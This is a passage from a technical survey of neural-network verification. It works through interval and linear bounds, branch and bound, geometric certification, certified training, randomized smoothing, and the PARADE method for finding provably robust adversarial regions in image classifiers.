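- Where x₁ is at least x₂, the margin is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 = 2x₂ − 0.5. Its smallest value is 0, when x₂ = 0.25.
- Where x₁ is less than x₂, the second ReLU gives zero and the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. Its smallest value is −0.25, at the corner (0, 0.25).

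The true minimum is therefore −0.25, and the answer is no.

#### Interval arithmetic

The simplest incomplete method is interval arithmetic, which records only the lowest and highest value each neuron can take:

1. x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.25 and 2, and x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 0.75.
2. After the ReLUs, the first neuron lies between 0.25 and 2 and the second between 0 and 0.75.
3. The margin is smallest when the first neuron is as low as possible and the second as high as possible, so it is at least 0.25 − 0.75 − 0.5 = −1.

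This bound is valid but far below the true minimum of −0.25. The first neuron falls to 0.25 only when x₁ is 0, and the second reaches 0.75 only when x₁ is 1. Interval arithmetic doesn't track that both neurons depend on x₁, so its bound combines two values that can't occur together. In a deep network, these errors build up from layer to layer.

#### Linear bounds

The verifiers DeepPoly and CROWN keep track of this dependence by bounding each neuron with linear expressions in the neurons before it, instead of two fixed numbers. In the example, only the second ReLU needs an approximation. The margin subtracts this ReLU's output, so a lower bound on the margin requires an upper bound on that output.

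If a ReLU's input z runs from l (negative) to u (positive), its graph is flat up to zero and then rises. The straight line between the two ends of this graph, its chord, is never below it:

ReLU(z) ≤ [u / (u − l)] · z − ul / (u − l).

Here l = −1 and u = 0.75. The slope is 0.75/1.75 = 3/7, and the offset happens to be 3/7 as well, so

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ (3/7)(x₁ − x₂) + 3/7.

Substituting the right-hand side into the margin gives a linear lower bound, L:

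L(x) = (x₁ + x₂) − (3/7)(x₁ − x₂) − 3/7 − 1/2 = (4/7)x₁ + (10/7)x₂ − 13/14.

Both coefficients are positive, so L is smallest when both inputs are at their lower limits, (0, 0.25). Its value there is 5/14 − 13/14 = −4/7, or about −0.57. This is still too low, but much closer to the true minimum than −1. The remaining error comes from the chord, which is about 0.32 above the real ReLU at that corner.

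No sound verifier could prove the claim for this box, because the claim is false. If the network added 0.1 at the end instead of subtracting 0.5, every margin would be 0.6 higher. The true minimum would then be 0.35, the linear bound about 0.03 and the interval bound −0.4. The network would give the target class everywhere in the box. DeepPoly would prove this, but interval arithmetic would return "unknown".

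For a deeper network, the verifier repeats the same steps. It finds a range for each neuron, draws the chords, and substitutes backwards one layer at a time until only the inputs remain. When a neuron's output increases the margin rather than reducing it, the verifier needs a line below the ReLU. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is valid, and the choice of slope affects how tight the final bound is. α-CROWN, a later version of CROWN, uses gradient ascent to tighten the bounds.

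#### What the linear bound shows about the box

A bound that is linear in the inputs gives more information than its minimum. L(x) is positive wherever

8x₁ + 20x₂ > 13,

and at all those points the true margin must be positive too. The line where the two sides are equal runs from (0, 0.65) to (1, 0.25). DeepPoly has therefore proven the claim for everything above this line, even though it failed for the box as a whole. The points still in doubt form a triangle in the lower left, which covers about 27% of the box. (The network really gives the other class in only about 4% of it.)

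Unlike the interval bound of −1, the coefficients also show which limit to tighten. Raising the lower limit of x₂ by 0.1 increases the minimum of L by 0.14, while doing the same for x₁ increases it by less than 0.06. Someone shrinking the box until a verifier can prove it should therefore raise the lower limit of x₂ first. Dimitrov and colleagues use linear bounds this way to shrink a region until the proof succeeds.

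### Branch and bound

A fast incomplete method can become complete through branch and bound, in which the verifier splits the problem when a bound is too loose. The verifier computes a lower bound for the whole region and stops if the bound is positive. If not, it looks for a counterexample, and if it finds none, it divides the region and bounds each part. It discards every part with a positive bound and keeps dividing the others.

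Suppose the verifier splits the example box at x₁ = 0.5. In the left half, x₁ − x₂ runs only from −1 to 0.25, so the chord is closer to the ReLU and the lower bound is −0.4. In the right half, the bound is −0.2. The bound for the whole box therefore rises from −0.57 to −0.4, and further splits would bring it closer to −0.25.

The verifier can also split on a neuron, as the exact solution above did when it treated x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ < x₂ separately. Once the sign of a neuron's input is fixed, the ReLU needs no chord, and in the example a single split gives the exact minimum. In general, the bounds become exact once the verifier has split on every undecided neuron. That could take exponentially many parts, but good bounds often let the verifier discard a part long before then. Splitting the inputs tends to work well when there are few of them, while splitting on neurons suits images, which have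 thousands of inputs.

A verifier could answer the question for this box without splitting it. L is smallest at (0, 0.25), so that is a natural point to test. The real margin there is −0.25, so the point is a counterexample.

Melis and colleagues report that the best current verifiers combine linear bounds with branch and bound. One of them, α,β-CROWN, can use its bounds to remove the parts of a region it has already proven and divide only the rest. Its developers report that this can more than halve the running time on some control engineering problems.

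### Rotation, scaling and brightness

If an attacker may change each pixel by up to a fixed amount, the permitted images form a box. The rotated versions of an image don't form a box, because the angle alone determines every pixel. A box large enough to hold every rotated version would also hold a huge number of images that combine pixels from different angles. A network may well misclassify some of these, and the proof would then fail because of images that no rotation can produce.

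Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, solved much of this problem with a tool called DeepG. For every pixel, it finds one linear bound below the pixel's value and one above it:

w · κ + b ≤ pixel value ≤ w′ · κ + b′.

Here κ is the list of transformation parameters, such as the angle, the scale and the changes in contrast and brightness. Since the bounds for all the pixels share the same κ, they keep much of the relationship between pixels that a box would lose. Together, the bounds enclose all the transformed images in a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. DeepPoly can start from these bounds because they are linear. Its final bound on the margin is then a linear function of these parameters, so it shows which angles or scales to exclude, as L did for x₁ and x₂.

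Balunović and colleagues illustrate the method with one pixel of a handwritten digit that turns by an angle φ of up to 45 degrees, or 0.79 radians. The grid of the rotated picture doesn't line up with the original, so the pixel's value is a weighted average of the four nearest original pixels, and it follows a curve as φ changes. DeepG finds the lower bound as follows:

1. It calculates the pixel's value at a few random angles. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. It then finds the line that stays as close as possible to these values without going above any of them, which is 1.07 − 0.90φ.
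2. The line may still be above the curve at angles it hasn't sampled, so DeepG calculates how large this error could be. It first works out a limit on how fast the gap between line and curve can change. Over a short range of angles, the gap then can't be much larger than it is in the middle. DeepG keeps dividing the ranges where the gap could be largest until it knows the maximum to within a chosen tolerance. Here it finds 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02.
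3. It lowers the line by the sum of these two numbers, to 0.97 − 0.90φ. The new line is below the curve at every angle in the range.

DeepG uses the random sample only to choose a good line. If the sample is unrepresentative, the second step finds a larger error and the bound is looser but still valid.

Splitting the range of parameters makes the bounds tighter, because a curve is closer to a straight line over a short range. For example, the chord of the curve y = φ² between 0 and 1 is up to 0.25 above it. Over either half of that range, the largest gap is 0.0625, a quarter as large. Real pixel curves also have kinks, where the gain is smaller. The tool then has to prove the claim separately for every piece. Ten pieces for each of four parameters would require 10,000 proofs, so the amount of computation grows quickly when several transformations are combined.

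Balunović and colleagues compared DeepG with an earlier method that applies interval arithmetic to each step of the transformation. They chose 100 test images at random from each dataset and excluded those the network misclassified before any transformation. The table shows the share of the remaining images for which an attack succeeded and the share for which each method proved the network's answer stays correct.

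| Images and permitted changes | Attack succeeded | Proven with intervals | Proven with DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, rotation up to 30° | 0% | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| Handwritten digits, shift up to 2 pixels in each direction | 1.0% | 0% | 77.0% |
| Handwritten digits, scaling up to 5%, rotation up to 5°, small changes in contrast and brightness | 0% | 0% | 34.0% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 10.8% | 28.4% | 87.8% |
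| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 2°, shearing up to 2% | 5.6% | 0% | 54.2% |

DeepG did far better in every row, but combined transformations were still difficult. In the third row, the attack never succeeded, yet DeepG proved the network safe in only a third of the cases. For the other two thirds, nobody knows whether the network is safe or the attack missed an adversarial example. The networks were small by current standards, with about 9,600 neurons for the digits and 45,000 for CIFAR-10.

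### What verifiers can handle now

Reluplex, the leading complete verifier in 2017, often timed out even on Carlini and colleagues' tiny digit classifier. Its best-known test was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs and 300 neurons. Kaulen and colleagues report that the original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

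ACAS Xu is now one of the easier tests in VNN-COMP, a competition held every year since 2020. In 2025, the organisers allowed 116 seconds for each of the 186 ACAS Xu queries. Three of the seven tools solved them all, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. One of the three, nnenum, needed less than two seconds for several queries. Faster hardware must account for part of the improvement since 2017, but better bounds and splitting clearly matter too.

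The competition gives a tool 10 points for each correct answer and none for a timeout, and deducts 150 for a wrong answer. It then scales the results so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. Over the 16 benchmarks of the main track, α,β-CROWN came first with 1,567 points, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430 and PyRAT with 1,228. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools seem to be converging on the same approach of combining linear bounds, computed on graphics processors, with branch and bound.

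Overall, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 queries in the main track, or about 95%. That figure is flattering, because 1,080 of the queries were about tiny sentence classifiers. Results on individual benchmarks are more informative:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs | Time limit per query | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
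| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| CIFAR-10 with vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 175 of 200 |

α,β-CROWN's developers proposed all three image benchmarks and deliberately made them hard by leaving out images that a basic version of CROWN could already verify, so α,β-CROWN would have solved a larger share of ordinary test images. On CIFAR-100, the tool NNV reported more proofs than α,β-CROWN, but a second check found that 19 of NNV's proofs were wrong. A later section discusses such errors.

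A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers have far fewer parameters than the CIFAR-100 networks, but α,β-CROWN solved a slightly smaller share of the queries about them. Transformers contain several kinds of nonlinear operation besides the ReLU, and each needs its own bounds. To make verification possible, the team limited the transformers to two or three layers and the change to each pixel to 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit for attacks on CIFAR-10.

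At the other extreme, α,β-CROWN solved all 18 queries about VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, though some allowed only a single pixel to change. It also solved every query about a set of image generators with up to 68 million parameters, but these generators have only five inputs. The size of the region and the number of inputs that vary can matter more than the size of the network. The training method can too, since developers can train a network to be easier to verify.

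MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, a worked example for the 2026 release of its commercial engineering software, also applies the verifier to the aircraft networks. The competition figures may already be out of date, since Wooding's *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (2026) announced the next round for 24 and 25 July 2026 in Lisbon.

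## Can a defence be proven instead of tested?

A proof can show that every possible attack on a defence will fail, which tests can't do. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner left out two defences with provable claims when they chose which ICLR 2018 defences to attack, one by Raghunathan and colleagues and one by Sinha and colleagues.

Suppose a verifier has proven that a network correctly classifies every image within 2/255 of a particular photograph. A better attack can't overturn this result, because the proof already covers every image the attack could find within that limit. An adversarial example there would mean the proof contained a mistake.

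The certificate doesn't cover an attacker who rotates the photograph by a few degrees or changes its pixels by 3/255. It also doesn't cover images for which the verifier found no proof, which can be the majority.

Running a verifier on the defences that perform best in tests doesn't work well. Melis and colleagues tried this with adversarially trained networks and could not verify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. They put the networks' certified accuracy at about zero, although one network kept 72% accuracy under AutoAttack. A provable defence therefore usually needs a network trained to be easy to verify, or a different kind of classifier.

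### Putting the bound into the training loss

Adversarial training relies on PGD's estimate of the worst loss in the permitted set, which can be too low. Certified training minimises an upper bound on that loss instead. In its simplest form, interval bound propagation (IBP), interval arithmetic gives a lower bound mᵢ on the margin of the true class over each rival class i, valid for the whole permitted set. The loss puts these bounds into the usual cross-entropy formula:

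L_IBP = log( 1 + Σᵢ exp(−mᵢ) ).

For example, suppose the true class beats its two rivals by 3 and 4 on the original image, but the intervals guarantee margins of only −1 and 0.5 over the permitted set. The ordinary loss is 0.07 and the interval loss is 1.46. Training reduces the interval loss by raising the guaranteed margins. Once both are above zero, the image has a certificate.

At each layer, interval arithmetic multiplies the uncertainty in each input by the absolute value of its weight and adds the results. If a neuron has two inputs with weights of 3 and −3, and each can vary by 0.1 either way, the neuron's interval extends 0.6 either way, even if the inputs always rise and fall together so that its real value never changes. Training therefore discourages large weights that cancel out, which is probably one reason certified networks are less accurate on ordinary images.

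### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Linear bounds, such as those of CROWN and DeepPoly, are usually much tighter than intervals, but Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that intervals were better for training. They trained the same small network on handwritten digits with several kinds of bound, and certified each network at a limit of 0.3 using the bound it was trained with. The network trained with intervals had 86.8% certified accuracy, and the one trained with CROWN's bounds had 70.2%.

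They also proved that a strictly tighter bound could never do worse if training always found the best possible weights. The problem must therefore be in how training searches for the weights, and they identified two causes.

The first is that some bounds jump as the weights change. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x runs from −1 to 1 and training adjusts w. For any w between −1 and 1, the true minimum of the output is 1, which interval arithmetic finds exactly. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with a line whose slope is 0 or 1, depending on whether the neuron's input range extends further below zero or above it. When w is zero or less, the slope is 0 and the bound is 1. As soon as w is positive, the slope becomes 1 and the bound drops to w, which is almost 0. The gradient on one side of the jump does not reflect the drop, and a large network has many such jumps.

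The second cause is sensitivity. The slope of a ReLU's chord depends on the bounds of earlier neurons, which in turn depend on the weights. After several layers of substitution, the final bound is a complicated function of the weights, and gradient descent can get stuck far from the best solution. Interval bounds depend on the weights in a much simpler way.

Jovanović and colleagues repeated the comparison on four datasets, and no tighter bound consistently beat intervals. Every tighter bound they tested was discontinuous, highly sensitive or both. Redesigning the bounds to fix one problem often made another worse, and none of the new versions beat intervals either. They could not measure exactly how much each property contributes.

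Newer methods mix the two kinds of training:

loss = (1 − α) · adversarial loss + α · L_IBP.

In Melis and colleagues' version, the adversarial part trains the network to give attacked images the same class probabilities that an adversarially trained "teacher" network gives the originals. The interval part needs very little weight. On TinyImageNet, they tried values of α from 0.05 to 0.0005. Lowering α improved accuracy on clean and attacked images. It also improved certified accuracy at first, but below a certain point certified accuracy fell sharply.

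The mixed loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst loss. This doesn't weaken the certificates, because α,β-CROWN checks the network separately after training.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the inside of the network. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed it as a provable defence, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the largest radius it can guarantee. The method turns any base classifier f into a smoothed classifier g:

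g(x) = the class c with the highest P( f(x + ε) = c ), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

In other words, it adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and answers with the class that f gives most often. If the top class has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, then g gives the same answer everywhere within an L2 distance of

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. If the runner-up class has all the remaining probability, the formula becomes R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and a top-class probability of 0.99, the radius is about 1.16.

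The proof relies on the fact that moving an image by δ moves its whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, so the old and new clouds overlap. Cohen and colleagues asked which base classifier would lose the most votes from such a move. With two classes, it is one that divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Even for this classifier, the top class keeps a probability of

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

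In the example, the top class still has at least 91% of the votes after a move of 0.5 and at least 63% after a move of 1.0. The guarantee ends at 1.16, where the top class's share could fall to 50%. The theorem assumes nothing about f, so f can be any size. For the same reason, proving a larger radius requires knowing more about f than these probabilities.

#### Why the guarantee is only probable

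Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certification program estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top class, then 100,000 fresh copies to find a lower confidence bound on its probability. They set the failure rate to 0.1%, so each certificate has at most that chance of giving a radius within which g isn't robust. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies in the example got the top class, the certified radius would be just under 1.15, slightly less than if the probability were known to be 0.99.

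The samples here are used to estimate a single probability, not to count how often an attack succeeds. The theorem turns that estimate into a claim about every point within the radius. The claim can be false if the random noise samples happen to be unrepresentative, but a more thorough search by an attacker can't make it false.

Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the confidence bound on p_A stays slightly below 1, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. More noise raises this limit but makes the images harder to classify.

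Certification is also slow. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify 50,000 ImageNet photographs this way at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Ordinary predictions need far fewer copies, but the vote may then be too close for the classifier to choose a class. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet test with σ = 0.25, the classifier declined to answer 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. Even within the certified radius, an attacker can make the classifier abstain by altering an image so that two classes are nearly tied.

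### What a proof costs in accuracy

The table compares Melis and colleagues' certified networks on CIFAR-10 with the adversarially trained networks that served as their teachers. Teacher and student have the same seven-layer design.

| L-infinity limit | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Certified | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
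| 2/255 | Adversarial only | 88.67% | 72.41% | About 0% |
| 8/255 | Certified | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| 8/255 | Adversarial only | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0% |

At 8/255, the certified network's true robust accuracy lies between 35.84% and 36.69%. The verifier has settled nearly every image, so a better verifier could add less than one percentage point. The main cost comes from the training, which lowers clean accuracy by about 20 points. (Elsewhere in the paper, the 8/255 teacher has 78.95% clean accuracy, which would make the loss about 25 points.)

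Progress has also been uneven. Plain interval training certifies 55.99% at 2/255 and 35.28% at 8/255, and newer methods have improved on it by about nine points at 2/255 but only about half a point at 8/255. SortNet, a network whose outputs can't change faster than its inputs, does better at 8/255, with 40.39% certified and 54.84% clean accuracy. Its certified accuracy is still far below the 66.56% that the leading tested network on RobustBench kept under AutoAttack in 2021, although that network was much larger and its figure is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

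For ImageNet, the strongest smoothing methods now use a diffusion model to remove the added noise before the classifier sees the image. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the diffusion model misjudges the noise, so the cleaned images differ from the ones the classifier was trained on. They searched for the noise that caused the most damaging errors and trained the classifier on the resulting images. The table shows certified accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets.

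| L2 radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 74% (79%) |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 64% (79%) |
| 2.0 | 19% (57%) | 40% (68%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 29% (68%) |

The newer figures come from only 100 photographs, so the 74% could easily be off by eight or nine points. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports 88.6% clean accuracy for a larger classifier of the same family without smoothing, which gives a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost to smoothing.

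These radii are also small for a photograph. A radius of 1.0 lets an attacker change one pixel value across its whole range, or 1,000 values by 8 brightness steps each. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and an attacker who spreads the change evenly over all of them can move each by less than one step. Covering every change of up to 8/255 per value would require a radius of about 12.

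On smaller images, smoothing and certified training give much closer results. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an L2 radius of 0.44 covers every change of up to 2/255 per value. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 62.8% of 500 test images at a radius of 0.5, with 75.2% clean accuracy. These figures are close to the 65.08% certified accuracy and 79.21% clean accuracy that certified training achieves at 2/255, though the smoothing guarantee is only probabilistic.

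### Valid certificates for the wrong class

A certificate guarantees that the classifier's answer stays the same near an input, but not that the answer is right. Researchers who measure certified accuracy know the correct class of every test image and count a certified answer only if it is correct. Someone who uses the classifier on a new image sees only the answer and its certificate, not the correct class.

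*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) introduced the "Shadow Attack", which is designed for this situation. It penalises changes that people would notice, rather than limiting the L2 or L-infinity size of the change. These include abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, large overall shifts in colour, and different changes to the red, green and blue channels. The result tends to be smooth patches of lighter and darker pixels.

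Against a smoothed classifier, the attack averages its loss over 400 noisy copies of the image, much as EOT does, so that most of the copies get the same wrong class. In one example, the classifier labelled a black swan as a hook, with a large certified radius. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the average certified radius was 0.65 for attacked images and 0.47 for unaltered ones. But on ImageNet with the same noise, it was 0.38 for attacked images and 0.61 for unaltered ones. The ImageNet attack tried only ten of the possible wrong classes, which may have weakened it.

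They also attacked networks trained with CROWN-IBP, a method that combines interval and linear bounds. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the larger networks gave a correct, certified answer for about 29% of unaltered images on average, and a wrong, certified answer for about 33% of attacked ones. (At 2/255, their table implies that about half of the attacked images got a wrong, certified answer, but their text puts the figure at roughly 15%.)

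None of this contradicts a theorem. Suppose the original image has a certified radius of 0.47 for the correct class, and the attacked copy has a radius of 0.65 for a wrong one. No image can belong to both regions, so the two images must be at least 1.12 apart. The attacker has moved the image further than either certificate covers. On CIFAR-10, a distance of 1.12 can be as little as five brightness steps per pixel value, so the change may still be hard to see.

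These defences never claimed to resist changes as large as the attack makes, so the attack doesn't invalidate their certificates. But a certificate doesn't show that nobody has tampered with the image, as a user might assume. It rules out only that someone changed the classifier's answer by moving the image less than the certified distance. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) makes the same point, that certificates can't distinguish clean images from adversarial ones. It also presents an attack that uses the certificates to find smaller adversarial changes, and reports that this reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%.

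For the CROWN-IBP networks, the certificate is a proof rather than a statistical estimate. If the defence's own verifier certifies a wrong answer at 8/255, the network gives that wrong class to every image within 8/255 of the attacked one. As long as the true class stays the same throughout that region, the attacked image is a provably robust adversarial example.

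## How is a region of proven adversarial examples found?

The Shadow Attack can only find regions up to the size of the defence's own certificate, on networks trained to be easy to verify. Dimitrov and colleagues designed PARADE, short for "Provably Robust Adversarial Examples", to find regions as large as possible, including on networks without such training.

In its basic form, PARADE looks for a box U, which gives every pixel j a lower limit lⱼ and an upper limit uⱼ. The ideal box would solve this problem:

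maximise the size of U, subject to: target class's margin over every rival > 0 for every x in U.

A handwritten digit with 784 pixels has 1,568 limits to choose, and a CIFAR-10 image has 6,144. Choosing them by gradient ascent on a verifier's lower bound on the true margin is slow, because every adjustment creates a new box and the verifier has to analyse the whole network again. Small changes to the limits can also shift the bound a lot, so the search must take many tiny steps. Dimitrov and colleagues found that a search from a bad starting box tends to get stuck at a small region, much as Jovanović and colleagues found that training with tight bounds can get stuck at poor weights. Gradient ascent also needs a verifier whose bounds can be differentiated, which rules out DeepG, the tool for rotations and other geometric changes.

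PARADE avoids most of this work by starting from a box that ordinary attacks have already explored and by using each of the verifier's bounds for a whole round of shrinking.

### Fitting a box around sampled attacks

PARADE first attacks the image thousands of times, with the same target class each time. For changes in pixel intensity, Dimitrov and colleagues collected 2,500 adversarial examples from PGD and another 2,500 from Frank-Wolfe, a different gradient method. For geometric changes, they tried random transformations, 15,000 for three parameters (such as rotation, scaling and shearing) and 50,000 for four. For each pixel or parameter, the starting box runs from the lowest to the highest value among the successful attacks.

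This box usually contains some images that the network classifies correctly, because it allows combinations of pixel changes that no attack used. If one attack darkens two neighbouring pixels and another brightens both, the box also includes images with one dark pixel and one bright one. The box can also miss part of the true adversarial region (Dimitrov, 2022, *Generating provably robust adversarial examples*), which makes the final region smaller but can't add correctly classified images to it. The box stays within the attacker's L-infinity limit because none of the sampled attacks changed any pixel by more than ε.

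### Shrinking the box until it verifies

PARADE then repeats the following steps, with DeepPoly as the verifier:

1. Ask the verifier for its linear lower bound on the target's margin, L(x) = a·x + b, which is valid throughout the current box. If there are several rival classes, use the one with the lowest bound. Let e be the minimum of L over the box.
2. If e is not negative, stop and return the box.
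3. Otherwise set p = c·|e|, where c is a number between 0 and 1. If p is below a small threshold, set it to 0.
4. Find the largest box inside the current one on which L is at least −p everywhere, and return to step 1.

The size of e is the amount by which the proof fails. With c = 0.5, each round is meant to remove half of it.

Step 4 is cheap because L stays fixed while the box shrinks, and its minimum is a linear function of the box's limits. For pixel changes, step 4 is therefore a linear program:

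maximise Σⱼ (uⱼ − lⱼ)

subject to Σⱼ [ max(aⱼ, 0)·lⱼ + min(aⱼ, 0)·uⱼ ] + b ≥ −p,

with the new limits inside the old ones. Standard solvers handle thousands of such limits efficiently.

Narrowing pixel j by one unit raises the minimum of L by |aⱼ|, so the program narrows the pixels with the largest coefficients first, down to a single value if necessary, and leaves most of the others unchanged. Dimitrov and colleagues also tried moving all the limits inwards by the same amount, which needs only a binary search. This produced smaller regions, because it narrows pixels that barely affect the bound as much as those that affect it strongly.

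### The example box

In the two-input example, the starting box has x₁ from 0 to 1 and x₂ from 0.25 to 1. DeepPoly's bound was

L(x) = (4/7)x₁ + (10/7)x₂ − 13/14,

with a minimum of −4/7. The coefficient of x₂ is larger, so the linear program raises only the lower limit of x₂.

Setting p = 0 at once raises that limit to 0.65, where the minimum of L is exactly zero. The box that remains has an area of 0.35. But the verifier calculated L for the original box, in which the input of the second ReLU could reach 0.75. In a smaller box it can't rise that far, so the chord lies closer to the real ReLU and the same points get a better bound. Shrinking in stages takes advantage of this. With c = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.1, the rounds are:

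| Round | Lower limit of x₂ | Minimum of L | p | New lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.571 | 0.286 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.45 | −0.245 | 0.123 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.54 | −0.104 | 0 (since 0.052 is below the threshold) | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.015 | | None; the box verifies |

The final box has an area of 0.38, about 9% more than with p = 0 from the start, but finding it takes two extra calls to the verifier. The largest box that the network actually assigns to the target class has both inputs above 0.25 and an area of just over 0.56. Most of the difference between these two areas comes from DeepPoly's loose bounds, since DeepPoly can't prove any box in this example with an area above about 0.41.

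Shrinking the box in stages can also succeed where p = 0 would be impossible. In a large network, L may be negative at every point of the starting box, and then no smaller box inside it can bring the minimum of L up to zero. A lower target can still be met, and the next bound will usually be better.

### Choosing c

When c is close to 1, each round removes little from the box, so the final region tends to be larger but takes longer to find. Dimitrov and colleagues tested this on a digit classifier with about 48,000 neurons. They allowed scaling by up to 20% and a shift of up to one pixel right and one pixel up. They started with 46 boxes, each for one image and one target class.

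| c | Boxes that led to a proven region | Median number of images, at least | Average time | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 25 | 10⁵⁹ | 264 seconds | 1.6 |
| 0.55 | 36 | 10⁵² | 333 seconds | 2.9 |
| 0.65 | 42 | 10⁶⁴ | 441 seconds | 4.5 |
| 0.75 | 44 | 10⁶⁷ | 585 seconds | 6.7 |
| 0.85 | 44 | 10¹¹³ | 871 seconds | 10.6 |

The number of successes levels off at 44, but the regions keep growing. The median is lower at 0.55 than at 0.45, perhaps because the 11 additional regions come from harder cases and are smaller. Dimitrov and colleagues chose 0.65 for most of their geometric experiments and 0.75 for CIFAR-10 images with four parameters. For pixel changes, where each round takes less computation, they started with c = 0.99 and multiplied it by 0.99 after every round.

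### A different objective for rotations and shifts

For geometric changes, the box contains ranges of angles, scales and shifts instead of pixel values, and L is a linear function of these parameters. Here Dimitrov and colleagues replaced the sum of the widths with the logarithm of the volume:

maximise Σⱼ log(uⱼ − lⱼ),

subject to the same constraints.

Suppose a box has three parameters, each with a range of 1, and their coefficients in L are 5, 2 and 1. The minimum of L has to rise by 6. The linear program reduces the first parameter's range to zero, which raises the minimum by 5, and halves the second's, which raises it by the remaining 1. If the first parameter were the rotation angle, the region would cover only one angle. The logarithm prevents this because it falls towards minus infinity as any range approaches zero. With the logarithm, the ranges are about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.67.

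Fixing a few pixels does little harm in an image with hundreds of them. The number of images in the box is the product of the number of values each pixel can take, and a fixed pixel still has one value. But a geometric region has only three or four parameters, so fixing one would defeat much of its purpose.

The logarithm makes the problem nonlinear, so Dimitrov and colleagues solved it with PGD, adjusting the limits of the box instead of the pixels of an image. They ran it from 50 starting points for digits and 500 for CIFAR-10, and kept the best result. They also divided most starting boxes in two, because DeepG is more precise over short ranges, then shrank each half separately and added up the sizes. The shrunken halves may no longer touch, in which case the result is two proven regions instead of the single connected one that their definition requires.

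### Soundness and convergence

Dimitrov and colleagues prove that any region PARADE returns is valid, as long as the verifier is sound. The argument is short. PARADE returns a box only when the verifier accepts that exact box in step 2, so the attacks, the value of c and the shrinking method affect only which boxes it proposes. For instance, the PGD step for geometric parameters occasionally leaves a box slightly too large for the constraint. This is harmless because the verifier checks the box in the next round anyway. (As written, the algorithm also accepts a bound of exactly zero, which would allow the target class to tie with a rival. A strict proof needs a positive bound.)

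They also prove that the shortfall falls exponentially, but this theorem needs a further assumption about the verifier, which they call objective-monotonicity. For any box X inside a larger box Y, the verifier's bound for X must be at least as good on X as its bound for Y:

min over X of L_X ≥ min over X of L_Y.

Let eᵢ be the minimum of L after i rounds. The shrinking step ensures that the old bound is at least c·eᵢ₋₁ throughout the new box. By the assumption, the new bound can't be worse, so eᵢ ≥ c·eᵢ₋₁, and therefore

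eᵢ ≥ cⁱ·e₀.

With c = 0.65, ten rounds reduce the shortfall to at most 1.3% of its original size. With c fixed at 0.99, reducing it to 1% could take about 460 rounds, while the decreasing values used for pixel changes need about 30. A shortfall that only shrinks by a constant factor might never reach zero, so the algorithm sets p to 0 once the shortfall is small enough.

DeepPoly doesn't always satisfy the assumption, because its lower line for a ReLU switches between slopes of 0 and 1, as CROWN's does. If shrinking the box narrows a neuron's input range from [−1.1, 1] to [−0.9, 1], the lower bound on its output drops from 0 to −0.9. Dimitrov and colleagues report that such cases exist for most practical verifiers but are uncommon.

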